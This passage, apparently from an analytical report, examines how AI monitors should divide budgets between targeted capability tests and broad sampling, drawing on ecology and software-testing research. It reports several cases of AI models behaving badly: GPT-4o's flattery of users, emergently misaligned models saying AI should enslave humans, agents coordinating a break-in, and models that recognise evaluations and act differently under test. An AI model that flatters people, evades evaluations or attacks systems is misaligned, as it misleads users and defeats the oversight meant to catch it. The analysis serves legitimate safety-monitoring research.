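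Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) appeared on July 28, about four months before the joint statement. It reports that Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that had survived two years of expert review. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The model also sped up the best attack on a weakened version of AES by 200 to 800 times. Neither result threatened systems in use, and neither is the weakness that the companies disclosed in December. But they were a clear public warning that AI could now do this kind of research.

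A single short AES task in a survey of fifty domains would probably have missed the ability. At first Claude would not attempt the AES problem because it considered an improvement impossible. A researcher had to keep telling it to look for new ideas, and it produced about a billion tokens before it had refined the attack. Each of the two July results cost roughly $100,000. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct.

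Easier cipher problems might have provided an earlier hint. Anthropic says that, within a year, models went from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. A broad programme could have caught part of that rise by testing each new model on a few already broken ciphers of increasing difficulty. Its designers would still have had to include ciphers in the sampling frame. Rapid progress in mathematics was a reason to do so, since cryptanalysis depends heavily on it.

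The government had more notice than the public. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration and the companies had been talking since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, though VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did.

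Defenders were lucky that a remedy already existed. Cryptographers had spent years developing new standards because they expected quantum computers to break the old ones, and the weaknesses found in December do not affect those new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. A safeguard designed against quantum computers therefore also worked against AI, which is a reason to judge a threat model partly by the range of dangers its safeguards would cover.

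### Persuasion

OpenAI took persuasion off its list in April 2025, and the strongest recent evidence about it has come from experiments by outside researchers. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a study from the AI Security Institute and Oxford, compared AI with people who persuade for a living or in competition. The AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

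*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

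These findings alone do not show that OpenAI was wrong to exclude persuasion. It did so because of its definition of severe harm, so a critic would also have to show how greater persuasive power could do harm on that scale. The experiment by Velez and colleagues is slight evidence against one route to large-scale harm, in which a popular chatbot quietly shifts its users' views. The 21-point effect is a reason to take open persuasion seriously, but a change of opinion on one policy falls far short of severe harm as OpenAI defines it.

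Both studies were targeted. Automated broad sampling could hardly have replaced them, because a model's ability to write a good argument is only weak evidence that people will change their minds or give money. After OpenAI dropped the subject from its testing, outside groups, including government organisations, still tested Mythos Preview for harmful manipulation and other risks.

### Flattery and emotional dependence

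On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Users quickly noticed and shared examples of it praising poor ideas or encouraging unwise decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its checks. Automated evaluations and trials with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear. It gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' concerns.

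Sycophancy was already well known. Sharma and colleagues had measured it in five AI assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), so OpenAI only needed to add an existing kind of test to its release process. Of the cases here, this is probably the one where low-effort broad sampling had the best chance of giving an earlier warning. A varied set of ordinary conversations, scored partly for flattery, could have revealed the change before release. The expert testers, whose work was close to open-ended red-teaming, did pick up a sign of the problem, but OpenAI had no rule for acting on it.

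Emotional dependence developed more slowly, and OpenAI had noticed the possibility earlier. Its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o mentions testers whose language suggested they had formed a bond with the model. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial with about 1,000 participants, in which people who used the chatbot more each day tended to report more loneliness and dependence. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so this association does not show which caused the other. In its account of the April failure, OpenAI says that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process.

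Both problems can do serious harm to individuals without meeting OpenAI's definition of severe harm. They are better examples of known risks that release tests didn't cover than of catastrophic threats that nobody had modeled. Dependence is also hard to find by sampling short tasks, because it develops over weeks as a person uses a model.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) came closest to discovering a danger that nobody had described. In *Emergent Misalignment*, they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code containing security flaws that the user was not told about, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no such answers.

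In another version of the experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. A model trained on these examples, which contained the same code, did not become broadly misaligned. The apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered more than the code.

Researchers discovered the effect by accident while studying whether models can describe behaviours they learned in training. The models trained on insecure code rated their own alignment strangely low. Misalignment was already a familiar threat model, but it was surprising that such narrow training could produce such broad misalignment. This matters to any developer that lets customers retrain its models.

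The behaviour appeared only after the extra training, so broad sampling of ordinary released models could not have found it, however many tasks it included. A programme that retrained models on various narrow datasets and then asked each one a few general questions might have found it sooner. Asking the questions would have taken little effort, but someone would have had to think of varying the training as well as the tasks.

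### Limits of the evidence

These cases, like the ecologists' examples, are well known because they turned out to be interesting, so they cannot show how often either approach succeeds. They can at most suggest rough values for a decision model.

Developers also look hardest in the domains on their lists, which makes the lists seem more complete than they are. Suppose 20 surprises occur, ten in listed domains and ten elsewhere, and monitors notice nine of those in listed domains but only one of the others. Nine of the ten known surprises would then come from listed domains, even though the lists covered only half of all the surprises.

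Secrecy keeps other cases out of the public record. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models, and that the reasons for keeping this regulation secret are unclear. Most available accounts come from the developers, who choose what to publish and may not know who in the company first noticed a surprise.

The number of unmodeled threats also depends on whose threat models count. Intelligence agencies have always worried about broken ciphers, but AI developers' published cyber thresholds did not mention them. Researchers had measured sycophancy two years before OpenAI's release tests failed to detect it. If a threat counts as unmodeled only when nobody has described it, emergent misalignment is the only candidate here, and even that was a new route to a known danger. The coordination among OpenAI's agents and the flattery in GPT-4o also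 qualify if a threat counts as unmodeled whenever the developer had no specific test for it.

| Case | Place on developers' lists | First noticed by | Warning | Could broad sampling have found it sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability of Mythos Preview | On OpenAI's list; Anthropic tested for it without a threshold | Anthropic, in targeted tests | Six weeks from widespread internal use to announcement | General scores gave a hint but did not identify the domain |
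| Hacking ability of Astra | On OpenAI's list, with thresholds | OpenAI, in targeted tests and expert assessments | Before release | Unlikely |
| Coordination in the Hugging Face break-in | Cyberattack listed, coordination unlisted | By-product of OpenAI's cyber evaluation | None before the harm | Unlikely with single agents; closer monitoring had a better chance |
| Weaknesses in cryptography | Part of cybersecurity, but with little published testing before July 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately, while testing unreleased models | About four months from Anthropic's July results to the joint statement | Possibly, with repeated cipher tasks |
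| Persuasion | Off OpenAI's main list since April 2025 | Outside researchers, in targeted experiments | Gradual, with no single event | Unlikely without human participants |
| Flattery in GPT-4o | Known to researchers, but absent from OpenAI's release tests | Some expert testers had doubts; users recognised the problem | None that OpenAI acted on before release | Yes, quite cheaply |
| Emotional dependence | Under study at OpenAI, but outside its release tests | OpenAI's testers, in 2024 | Months | Partly; short tasks would miss gradual effects |
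| Emergent misalignment | Misalignment familiar, this route to it undescribed | Outside researchers, as a by-product | Before any known harm | Only by sampling retrained models |

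## A decision model for dividing the budget

A monitor that expects its tests to miss some surprises must still decide how much to spend looking for them. Wintle and colleagues proposed a mathematical model for this decision in their reply to Nichols and Williams. They developed it for wildlife monitoring, but it applies to any monitor with a fixed budget.

### The formula

The formula divides the budget between a targeted programme and a broad one. Either programme may achieve a known aim, such as finding out whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold. Either may also notice a threat that nobody foresaw. The expected value of a division is

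V(*v*) = R[1 − (1 − q₁(*v*))(1 − q₂(B − *v*))] − *f*C(1 − p₁(*v*))(1 − p₂(B − *v*))

- B is the whole budget. The targeted programme gets *v* and the broad one gets the rest, B − *v*.
- R is the reward for achieving the known aim.
- q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that the targeted and broad programmes, respectively, achieve that aim. Each depends on how much the programme spends.
- *f* is the probability that an unforeseen threat emerges, and C is the damage it does if nobody notices it. Their product, *f*C, is the expected loss from surprises without any monitoring.
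- p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the targeted and broad programmes, respectively, notice such a threat if it emerges.

The formula multiplies the programmes' chances of failure. If the targeted programme has an 80% chance of achieving the known aim and the broad one has a 30% chance, both fail 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% of the time, so the monitor earns the reward 86% of the time. The second half of the formula subtracts the loss expected when both programmes miss a surprise. R and C must be in the same units, such as dollars or lives, so the monitor has to state how much preventing a surprise is worth compared with handling a known danger better.

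Wintle and colleagues assume that a programme with no money finds nothing and that extra money never makes it worse. They expect returns to diminish, at least at higher levels of spending. They also assume that, for the same money, targeted monitoring achieves the known aim at least as well as broad monitoring.

Their remaining assumption, which they call "the crux of the matter", is that broad monitoring detects surprises at least as well as targeted monitoring. Nichols and Williams dispute this, and the by-product discoveries at Hubbard Brook and in OpenAI's cyber evaluation are reasons to take their doubts seriously.

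Multiplying the chances of failure is also valid only if the two programmes fail independently, which is doubtful for AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that models increasingly recognise evaluations and behave differently in them. A model that hid an ability from a targeted test might well hide it from a broad one too, in which case a second programme would add less protection than the formula predicts.

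### The two extremes

The simplest use of the formula is to compare spending everything on one programme with spending everything on the other. Putting the whole budget into broad monitoring is better than putting it all into targeted monitoring when

p₂(B) − p₁(B) > (R/*f*C)[q₁(B) − q₂(B)]

Suppose the targeted programme is 60 percentage points more likely to achieve the known aim, and the expected loss from surprises is twice the reward for achieving that aim. To be the better choice, the broad programme would have to be more than 30 points more likely to detect surprises. If the reward were ten times the expected loss, the broad programme would need an advantage of more than 600 points, which is impossible.

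Wintle and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is hard to meet. But the condition compares only the two extremes, so broad monitoring may still deserve some of the budget when it isn't met. Their example shows how large the difference can be.

In the example, managers look after about 200 colonies of a threatened insect. Good management would add 10 colonies (R), and an unforeseen disaster, which has a 1% chance of happening (*f*), would destroy 100 (C). With a budget of $100,000, spending everything on targeted monitoring yields an expected gain of 7.0 colonies, compared with 2.05 for broad monitoring. The best division is 57% targeted and 43% broad. If the budget is below about $70,000, it is best to spend all of it on targeted monitoring.

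The mix results from diminishing returns. The targeted programme's chance of achieving the known aim levels off at 80% once it has about $60,000. Further spending on it adds almost nothing, so the money is more useful in broad monitoring, where the first dollars still have an effect.

However, most of the benefit of broad monitoring in this example comes from a second chance at the known aim rather than from detecting surprises. The published figures imply that even with the whole budget, broad monitoring would have only about a 5% chance of noticing the disaster. Since the expected loss is one colony, that chance is worth at most 0.05 colonies. In the 20% of cases where the targeted programme fails, broad monitoring has up to a 30% chance of achieving the known aim, which is worth up to 10 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6 colonies, or twelve times as much. The 57% figure therefore illustrates diminishing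 returns well but is a poor guide to the value of looking for unforeseen threats.

### An AI example with invented numbers

An example for AI can give surprises a larger role. All the numbers here are invented. The monitor has a budget of 100 units, the reward R is 1, and the four probabilities depend on spending *x* as follows:

- q₁(*x*) = 0.9(1 − e^(−*x*/20))
- q₂(*x*) = 0.3(1 − e^(−*x*/40))
- p₁(*x*) = 0.05(1 − e^(−*x*/40))
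- p₂(*x*) = 0.4(1 − e^(−*x*/40))

The number in front of each bracket is the maximum probability the programme can approach, however much it spends. The number under *x* is the spending needed to reach 63% of that maximum, so a smaller number means faster improvement. Targeted tests are therefore very good at answering known questions and improve quickly with spending, but they rarely detect anything else. Broad sampling improves more slowly but can eventually detect up to 40% of surprises.

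The first 20 units of targeted spending raise the chance of achieving the known aim from zero to 57%. The last 20 units, from 80 to 100, raise it only from 88.4% to 89.4%. Spending those last 20 units on broad sampling instead would give the monitor a 16% chance of detecting a surprise.

The best division depends on the expected loss from surprises, *f*C. The table gives the value of the best division and of three simpler policies at three levels of this loss.

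| Expected loss *f*C | Best targeted share | Value at the best share | Value if all targeted | Value if all broad | Value at 58% targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 58% | 0.52 | 0.42 | −0.04 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 42% | −0.50 | −1.01 | −0.99 | −0.54 |

When the expected loss from surprises is 2, spending the whole budget on broad tests is slightly better than spending it all on targeted tests. But the best division still puts 42% into targeted tests, and its net loss is about half that of either extreme. With these curves, the monitor should abandon targeted tests altogether only if the expected loss from surprises is more than a thousand times the reward.

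The last column shows the results for a monitor that always spends 58% on targeted tests because it does not know the true loss. It does nearly as well as the best division across a twentyfold range of losses. A monitor that spent everything on targeted tests would lose little if surprises were minor but a great deal if they were severe. In this example, a rough guess at *f*C is enough to justify a sizeable reserve for broad sampling.

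The best split also depends on the size of the budget. With an expected loss of 0.5, a monitor with less than about 39 units should spend all of them on targeted tests. With 60 units the best targeted share is 76%, and with 100 it is 58%. Roughly 70% of the money added between 40 and 100 units goes to broad sampling. A small organisation and a large one could therefore reasonably choose different mixes even if they agreed about every danger. Wintle and colleagues caution that this pattern, in which broad monitoring starts only when budgets are generous, does not hold in general.

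The best split depends heavily on how well broad sampling works. Suppose it never helps with the known aim (q₂ = 0) and can detect at most 6% of surprises instead of 40%. The best share of the budget for targeted tests then rises from 58% to about 90%, and that split is worth less than half a per cent more than spending everything on targeted tests. Setting q₂ to zero alone raises the share only to 64%, so most of the rise comes from the poorer detection of surprises.

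A monitor that does not know how well broad sampling works can compare how much it would lose by spending too much or too little on it. If it spends 42% of its budget on broad sampling and the method turns out to be weak, it loses 0.03 compared with the best division. If it spends only 10% and the method turns out to be strong, it loses 0.06. On these invented numbers, spending too little is the worse mistake, but the difference is too small to settle the question for a real monitor, whose curves may look quite different.

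### Where the inputs could come from

The chance of achieving a known aim, q₁, is the easiest input to estimate. Wintle and colleagues treat it as statistical power, which evaluators can calculate before they run a test. If forecasters had been right that 27% of novices would succeed with AI and 12% without it, Active Site's laboratory trial would have had about a 65% chance of detecting the difference, by a standard approximation. But only 6.6% succeeded without AI, and at that baseline the trial had little more than a one-in-four chance of detecting a doubling. So even q₁ can be much lower than planned when experts misjudge the task's difficulty.

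The reward can be estimated roughly from the decision the test informs. For a developer, it might be the harm avoided by installing safeguards in time, less their cost if they prove unnecessary. The estimate requires judgement, but anyone who commissions a $1.9 million trial has already made a similar judgement, at least implicitly.

The frequency, cost and detectability of surprises are much harder to estimate. Wintle and colleagues propose using past surprises to bound all three. Health agencies, for instance, could count the new diseases that appeared over 20 years, measure how long each went unnoticed, and compare those delays with what the agencies spent on monitoring. Wintle and colleagues think the frequency of surprises within one field or jurisdiction can be estimated to within a factor of ten.

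AI's record is very short. Since early 2025, between one and three of the best-known surprises count as unmodeled, depending on the definition, and none of them caused harm on the scale that OpenAI calls severe. This is only weak evidence that severe surprises are rare, because even if they arrived at an average rate of 1.5 a year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in two years. The yearly rate could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to more than one.

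Existing benchmarks provide little evidence about how often a search for unforeseen behaviour succeeds, or how much harm such behaviour would cause. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 tested for known risks in predetermined ways, while only two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Those two did find unexpected effects, including herding among groups of AI agents, so such searches can succeed, but two benchmarks are too few to show how often. The review also found that only 36 of the 210 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justified their scale.

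*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that people often discover unexpected capabilities only after a system has been developed and deployed. This suggests that early detection is poor, although the paper gives no rate. A monitor could get a rough first estimate of p₂ by running a few dozen rounds of an experiment. In each round, one team would train an unusual ability into a model, and a second team, which did not know what the ability was, would try to find it by broad sampling. The estimate would probably be too high, because the first team can only hide abilities it has thought of.

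Biosecurity is an example of what monitors can do with better records. *Optimal allocation of resources among general and species-specific tools* (Nguyen, Chu and colleagues, 2024) considers how New Zealand should watch for wood-boring insects arriving near its ports. General traps attract most such species but have only a 15% chance of detecting a nearby population. Specialised traps have an 80% chance but work for only 5% of species, all of them highly damaging. The estimate of how often new species arrive is based on records from 1980 to 2011.

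Across four port regions, specialised traps made up between 9% and 29% of the best mix. In Auckland, general traps alone cut the expected cost over the programme's life from $4.5 billion to $858 million. Adding specialised traps reduced it only to $811 million. Broad monitoring produced most of the savings here, whereas Wintle and colleagues' example favoured targeted monitoring.

General traps did well partly because Nguyen and colleagues assumed that these traps could catch every species. When general traps missed the species that specialised traps were built for, the best share of specialised traps rose to between 25% and 40%. When a fifth of species escaped both kinds of trap, total costs rose steeply in every region. An AI monitor has no evidence that its sampling frame is nearly as inclusive as the traps in the main example. The New Zealand result is a good reason to widen the frame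 before spending more on drawing tasks from it.

Even experienced agencies find the data difficult to assemble. In *Application of a new method based on portfolio theory*, Arthur, Giannini and colleagues used past detections and models of wind-borne arrivals to divide plant inspections among sites in northern Australia. Their method accounts for both the expected number of detections and its uncertainty. The results broadly matched the existing expert-based plan but were more refined. Compiling the data was "a major undertaking". The typical surveys had also never detected any of the pests known to have reached Darwin, most of which probably came through regulated routes. An arrival rate estimated from those surveys alone would have been zero.

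### Can anyone estimate an unknown threat?

In a scathing review on his website, the operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich (2010, *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*) argues that the model contradicts itself, because a threat is not an unknown unknown if a monitor can reliably estimate how likely it is, what it would cost and whether a programme would detect it. In his view, Wintle and colleagues replace the hard problem with an easier one by assuming that they have the missing numbers. He suggests that their paper's title should refer to "known unknowns".

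This objection is logically too strong. Wintle and colleagues propose to estimate how often a class of events occurs, which does not require knowledge of any particular event. An insurer can estimate how many house fires will occur next year without knowing which houses will burn or why, and a monitor might similarly estimate how often unforeseen threats emerge without being able to describe the next one.

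Sniedovich's complaint about quality is harder to answer. The paper sets no standard that an estimate must meet before a monitor uses it, so a careless guess can produce a precise-looking budget. An insurer has records of many thousands of fires, and houses change slowly, whereas AI monitors have records of only a handful of surprises. Those surprises were found by methods that favour some kinds over others, and they come from systems that change within months.

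In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) add that people tend to infer future risks only from past experience. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes while a separate group, working like insurance underwriters, estimates their probability and cost. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium from a specified street corner in Atlanta, although no such attack had occurred.

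This could improve guesses at the size of C, because it would give the monitor worked examples of severe losses. It is less helpful for *f*, because once somebody has written a scenario and underwriters have priced it, the danger has a threat model and belongs on the known side of the formula. Carpenter and colleagues treat imagined and unimagined events as separate categories. Repeated speculation moves events from the unimagined category to the imagined one, but those that remain unimagined still have no price.

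Sniedovich also criticizes info-gap decision theory, one of several methods that Wintle and colleagues suggest for handling uncertain inputs. The method measures how far an estimate can be wrong before a plan stops performing acceptably. Sniedovich objects that it tests only values around a single estimate, so it offers little protection if that estimate is wildly wrong. His 2012 article, *Black Swans, New Nostradamuses, Voodoo decision theories*, discusses misconceptions about severe uncertainty more generally. A monitor can avoid this problem with info-gap theory by testing values that are far apart, as in the AI example for *f*C, but must still decide how wide the range should be.

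Wintle and colleagues also make a more modest claim, which the criticism does not undermine. They say their model may be most useful in practice as an aid to discussion, because it makes people state what they believe. Two monitors who disagree about how much to reserve for broad sampling can use it to find out whether they disagree about how often surprises occur, how much damage they cause, or how likely they are to be noticed. The AI example shows that the last of these may be the most valuable to investigate.

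### Settling for an acceptable outcome

When nobody knows how often threats arrive, a monitor can choose a division of the budget that avoids unacceptable results instead of seeking the best one. Thompson, Cannon and Burgman (2012), in *Surveillance for threatened and invasive species when uncertainty is severe*, take this approach to illegal wildlife trade and the spread of pests. They work out how to divide inspections between two facilities based on how often invasive species arrive at each, and develop decision methods that aim for acceptable outcomes when uncertainty is severe.

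A version of this idea works in the AI example. Suppose the monitor wants at least an 85% chance of achieving its known aim and at least a 20% chance of noticing a surprise if one emerges. Any targeted share between about 46% and 78% meets both requirements. The monitor can calculate this range without values for *f* or C, two of the three weakest inputs.

It does need p₁ and p₂. If broad sampling can notice at most 6% of surprises, no division of any budget meets the 20% requirement, because even unlimited spending on both programmes would give a chance of less than 11%. The monitor would then need a better method rather than a larger reserve. The monitor would also have to defend the choice of 85% and 20%. Those requirements rest on an unstated judgement about how much surprises matter, which the original formula makes explicit.

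### What the formula leaves out

The formula divides money between two programmes but does not divide the targeted share among domains. One way to do that comes from work on airport security by William Press, which Schneier (2010) quotes in *More Research on the Effectiveness of Terrorist Profiling*. When choosing travellers for extra screening, the best strategy is to screen people in proportion to the square root of their prior probability of being terrorists. Screening in proportion to the probability itself is no more efficient than choosing at random, because the screeners keep rechecking innocent people who look suspicious.

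The same mathematics applies to a monitor if the time it takes to find a danger in a domain is inversely proportional to that domain's share of the tests. If domain *i* causes harm at a rate *h*ᵢ until the monitor finds the danger, and receives a share *s*ᵢ of the tests, the total harm is proportional to the sum of *h*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ. The total is smallest when each share is proportional to √*h*ᵢ. In the earlier example of five domains, where expected deaths fall tenfold at each step from 1,000 to 0.1 a year, equal shares and shares proportional to harm produce the same total harm. Square-root shares reduce that total by 62%. They give the three least dangerous domains a combined 10% or so of the tests, compared with 1% under proportional shares.

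This rule supports concentrating the budget while leaving some money for minor domains. It can't assign a share to an unlisted domain without a guess at how dangerous it is, and it assumes that the monitor draws each test at random without using earlier results.

Intelligent adversaries are a more serious omission. Unlike a tumour disease, a criminal can read an AI company's safety framework and choose a kind of attack that it does not cover. In the formula, *f* stays the same however the monitor spends its money. If attackers moved away from watched domains, extra targeted spending would make unforeseen attacks more likely, and the formula would allocate too much to targeted monitoring. This problem applies only to threats that depend on someone's choice of target. Broad sampling from a confidential pool of tasks would be harder to evade, but it would not stop an attacker who finds a new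 use for an ability that the monitor considers harmless.

The formula also treats noticing a threat as equivalent to preventing it. OpenAI noticed its agents' coordinated attack on Hugging Face only after the break-in. If half of all discoveries came too late to help, the effective values of p₁ and p₂ in the AI example would halve, and the best targeted share would rise from 58% to about 66% at an expected loss of 0.5. A programme that finds fewer surprises but months earlier could be the better investment. Wintle and colleagues recognise that detection depends on time and suggest estimating it with the methods medical researchers use for survival times. In Nguyen and colleagues' model, each insect population spreads and becomes more expensive to eradicate until a trap detects it.

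*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets priorities by how much time there is to intervene. It recommends long-term monitoring for widespread harms that build gradually and leave a relatively long time to act. By that standard, broad sampling suits emotional dependence better than a sudden cyberattack, for which safeguards have to be ready in advance. Some companies may not be able to act on what they discover. Stelling and colleagues scored one framework zero both for looking for new risks after release and for having a way to incorporate any that turned up.

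The model also leaves out false alarms. Broad sampling produces many odd results, and paying analysts to check them comes out of the same budget. If half the broad programme's money goes on checking, only half is left for new tests. A monitor should include the cost of checking when it estimates p₂, or it will underestimate the cost of broad sampling.

Finally, the formula divides the budget once, although a monitor can change its plans as results come in. In tests of AI agents, *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) found that a fixed schedule wastes a large share of a small budget. A monitor learns more slowly about surprises. If a year of broad sampling finds nothing, there may have been no surprises, which is a reason to cut the reserve, or the tests may have been unable to detect them, which is a reason to change the method. Only a separate check on detection, such as searching for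 abilities that another team has hidden, can help the monitor tell which explanation is right.

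## What software testing shows about aimed and random search

When a program passes every test, software testers face the same difficulty as a monitor whose sampling finds nothing. Researchers have compared aimed tests with random ones since the 1980s, with more exact results than anyone has yet reached for AI.

*Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) traces the dispute over random testing to two textbooks. One recommended random tests for the final check of a program, and a year later the other called random testing probably the poorest method.

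### What dividing up the inputs achieves

In partition testing, the tester divides a program's possible inputs into classes and runs at least one test from each. The classes might correspond to the program's features or to paths through its code. If every input in a class exposed the same faults, one test per class would find every fault. In random testing, the tester ignores the classes and picks inputs at random from the whole set. For an AI monitor, partition testing is like testing every domain on a list, and random testing is like drawing tasks from one large pool.

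Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, used simulations to compare partition testing with random testing. They divided the inputs into 25 or 50 classes of random size, then compared running one test per class with running the same number of random tests. Each class had a 2% chance of failing on at least 98% of its inputs, and otherwise failed on fewer than 4.9%. Partition testing was only slightly more likely to find at least one failure. On average, 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests, so random testing would often be more efficient once testers counted the work of devising the classes.

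Hamlet and Taylor (1990) found this so surprising that they reran the simulation in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*. They varied the number of classes, the number of tests in each, the share of classes with high failure rates, and how alike the inputs within a class were. Random testing was at least 80% as effective as partition testing in every variation.

A simple case shows why random testing does so well. Suppose there are *K* classes of equal size and the program fails on every input in one of them. One test per class is certain to find the fault. The probability that *K* random tests all miss it is (1 − 1/*K*)^*K*, which is about 37% when *K* is large. Random testing therefore finds the fault about 63% of the time, even though the classes isolate it perfectly.

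The gap grew when Hamlet and Taylor made the classes with high failure rates harder to reach at random. Random testing was then as little as 77% as effective as partition testing. They concluded that partition testing has a clear advantage only when it puts extra tests where failures are likely.

A proposed method called suspicion testing gives extra tests to the parts of a program most likely to be faulty. These include routines written by the least experienced programmer, routines that have failed before, and routines that make a designer uneasy. An AI monitor might similarly give extra checks to domains where recent training has changed a model most, or where earlier models behaved unexpectedly.

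Weyuker and Jeng (1991) used a proof instead of simulations. As Chen and colleagues state the theorem, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, wherever the failures are, if all classes are the same size and receive the same number of tests. The two methods are equally good if every class also contains the same number of failing inputs. The proof assumes that the classes do not overlap and that the tester draws each test independently, with every input in a class equally likely. If the classes differ in size, partition testing can be far worse than random testing, for instance when most failures lie in a large class that receives only one test.

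Chen and colleagues extend the guarantee to classes of unequal size, provided that each receives tests in proportion to its size. They also report a proof that no other allocation is safe for every program. This rule is a cautious one for testers who know nothing about where the faults are. Chen and colleagues say that testers with good information may do better by departing from it. The rule is hard to apply to AI because a domain has no natural size. Whether cybersecurity makes up a larger share of a task pool than chemistry depends on how many tasks people have written for each.

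In *Partition testing vs. random testing*, Gutjahr (1999) made a stronger case for covering every class. Earlier analyses had treated each class's failure rate as a fixed number, but testers are usually uncertain about it. Gutjahr instead modelled the rates as independent random variables with the same expected value. Under this model, partition testing can be up to *k* times as likely as random testing to find a fault, where *k* is the number of classes. At worst, the two methods are equally likely to find one, as Weyuker and Jeng found for equal failure rates.

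An example shows where the factor of *k* comes from. Suppose each of ten classes has a 1% chance of failing on every input, and one class contains nearly all the inputs. Ten random tests will almost all fall in the large class, so they have about a 1% chance of finding a fault, while one test in each class has a 9.6% chance. Prandi and colleagues' pool of benchmark questions is similarly lopsided, so random draws from it would mostly retest the exam knowledge that MMLU covers.

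*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) also argues that some earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing were wrong. The early simulations are therefore a poor reason to abandon lists of domains, though they give more reason to doubt that a carefully organised list finds much more than random draws unless the list-maker knows something about where the danger is.

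### How reliable a suspicion has to be

Suppose a monitor can run a total of 100 tests across ten domains of equal size. One domain contains a dangerous ability, and each test there has a 10% chance of revealing it. The monitor suspects four of the domains.

If the monitor runs ten tests in every domain, it has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding the ability. Drawing all 100 tests at random from the ten domains would give a 63% chance, slightly less, as Weyuker and Jeng's theorem predicts. If the monitor runs 25 tests in each suspected domain, it has a 93% chance when the ability is in one of them and no chance when it isn't. A mixed plan might put 19 tests in each suspected domain and four in each of the others.

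| Plan | Suspicion right | Suspicion wrong | Suspicion 70% reliable | Suspicion 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even: 10 tests everywhere | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Aimed: 25 in each suspected domain | 93% | 0% | 65% | 84% |
| Mixed: 19 in each suspected domain, 4 elsewhere | 86% | 34% | 71% | 81% |

Aiming beats the even plan only if the suspicion is right more than about 70% of the time. Four domains picked at random would include the right one 40% of the time, so the monitor's judgement has to be much better than chance. The mixed plan beats the other two when the suspicion is between about 59% and 84% reliable, because tests within a domain have diminishing returns. If the suspicion is more than about 90% reliable, the monitor should put every test into the suspected domains.

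These figures depend on how easily a test reveals the ability. If each test in the right domain had only a 1% chance of success, 25 tests would be far from enough to exhaust a suspected domain. With a 70% reliable suspicion, the aimed plan would then find the ability 16% of the time, the mixed plan 13% and the even plan 10%. Aiming would be worthwhile whenever the suspicion was more than 43% reliable, which is barely better than chance. Spreading tests thinly therefore works well for abilities that show up readily, but poorly for those that need a long search, such as finding the attack on AES, which took Claude about a billion tokens.

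The monitor also has to know how accurate its suspicions are. Chen and colleagues describe work by Frankl and others (1998), who warned against relying on testers' opinions of their own judgement without measuring it. An AI monitor could list the domains it suspects before each new model arrives, then count how often the surprises fall inside them. This requires testing other domains too, because a monitor that tests only where it expects danger will never discover that it was looking in the wrong place. Even a few tests elsewhere are a useful check on its judgement.

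### When cheap tests beat better ones

In the ten-domain example, every test takes the same effort. In practice, aimed tests usually take more, because someone has to work out where to aim them. Böhme and Paul (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, asked how much extra effort an aimed test is worth.

In one model of software testing, the inputs in a class either all fail or all pass. An ideal systematic tester knows the boundaries of the classes but not which ones fail, and it tries one input from each class in random order. Each systematic test takes *c* times as long as a random one. Random testing wastes a growing share of its tests on classes it has already visited, but at first it finds new classes quickly.

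The first goal they considered is to show that the program works for a given share *x* of its inputs. A tester reaches this goal by checking classes that together contain that share. Random testing is faster on average whenever *c* is greater than

1/(e*x*(1 − *x*))

where e is about 2.718. The formula holds for any mix of class sizes, as long as *x* is at least 63%. When the classes are all the same size, and there are many of them, the break-even point is lower, at ln(1/(1 − *x*))/*x*.

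| Share of inputs to cover | Highest cost ratio, equal classes | Upper limit, any mix of classes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
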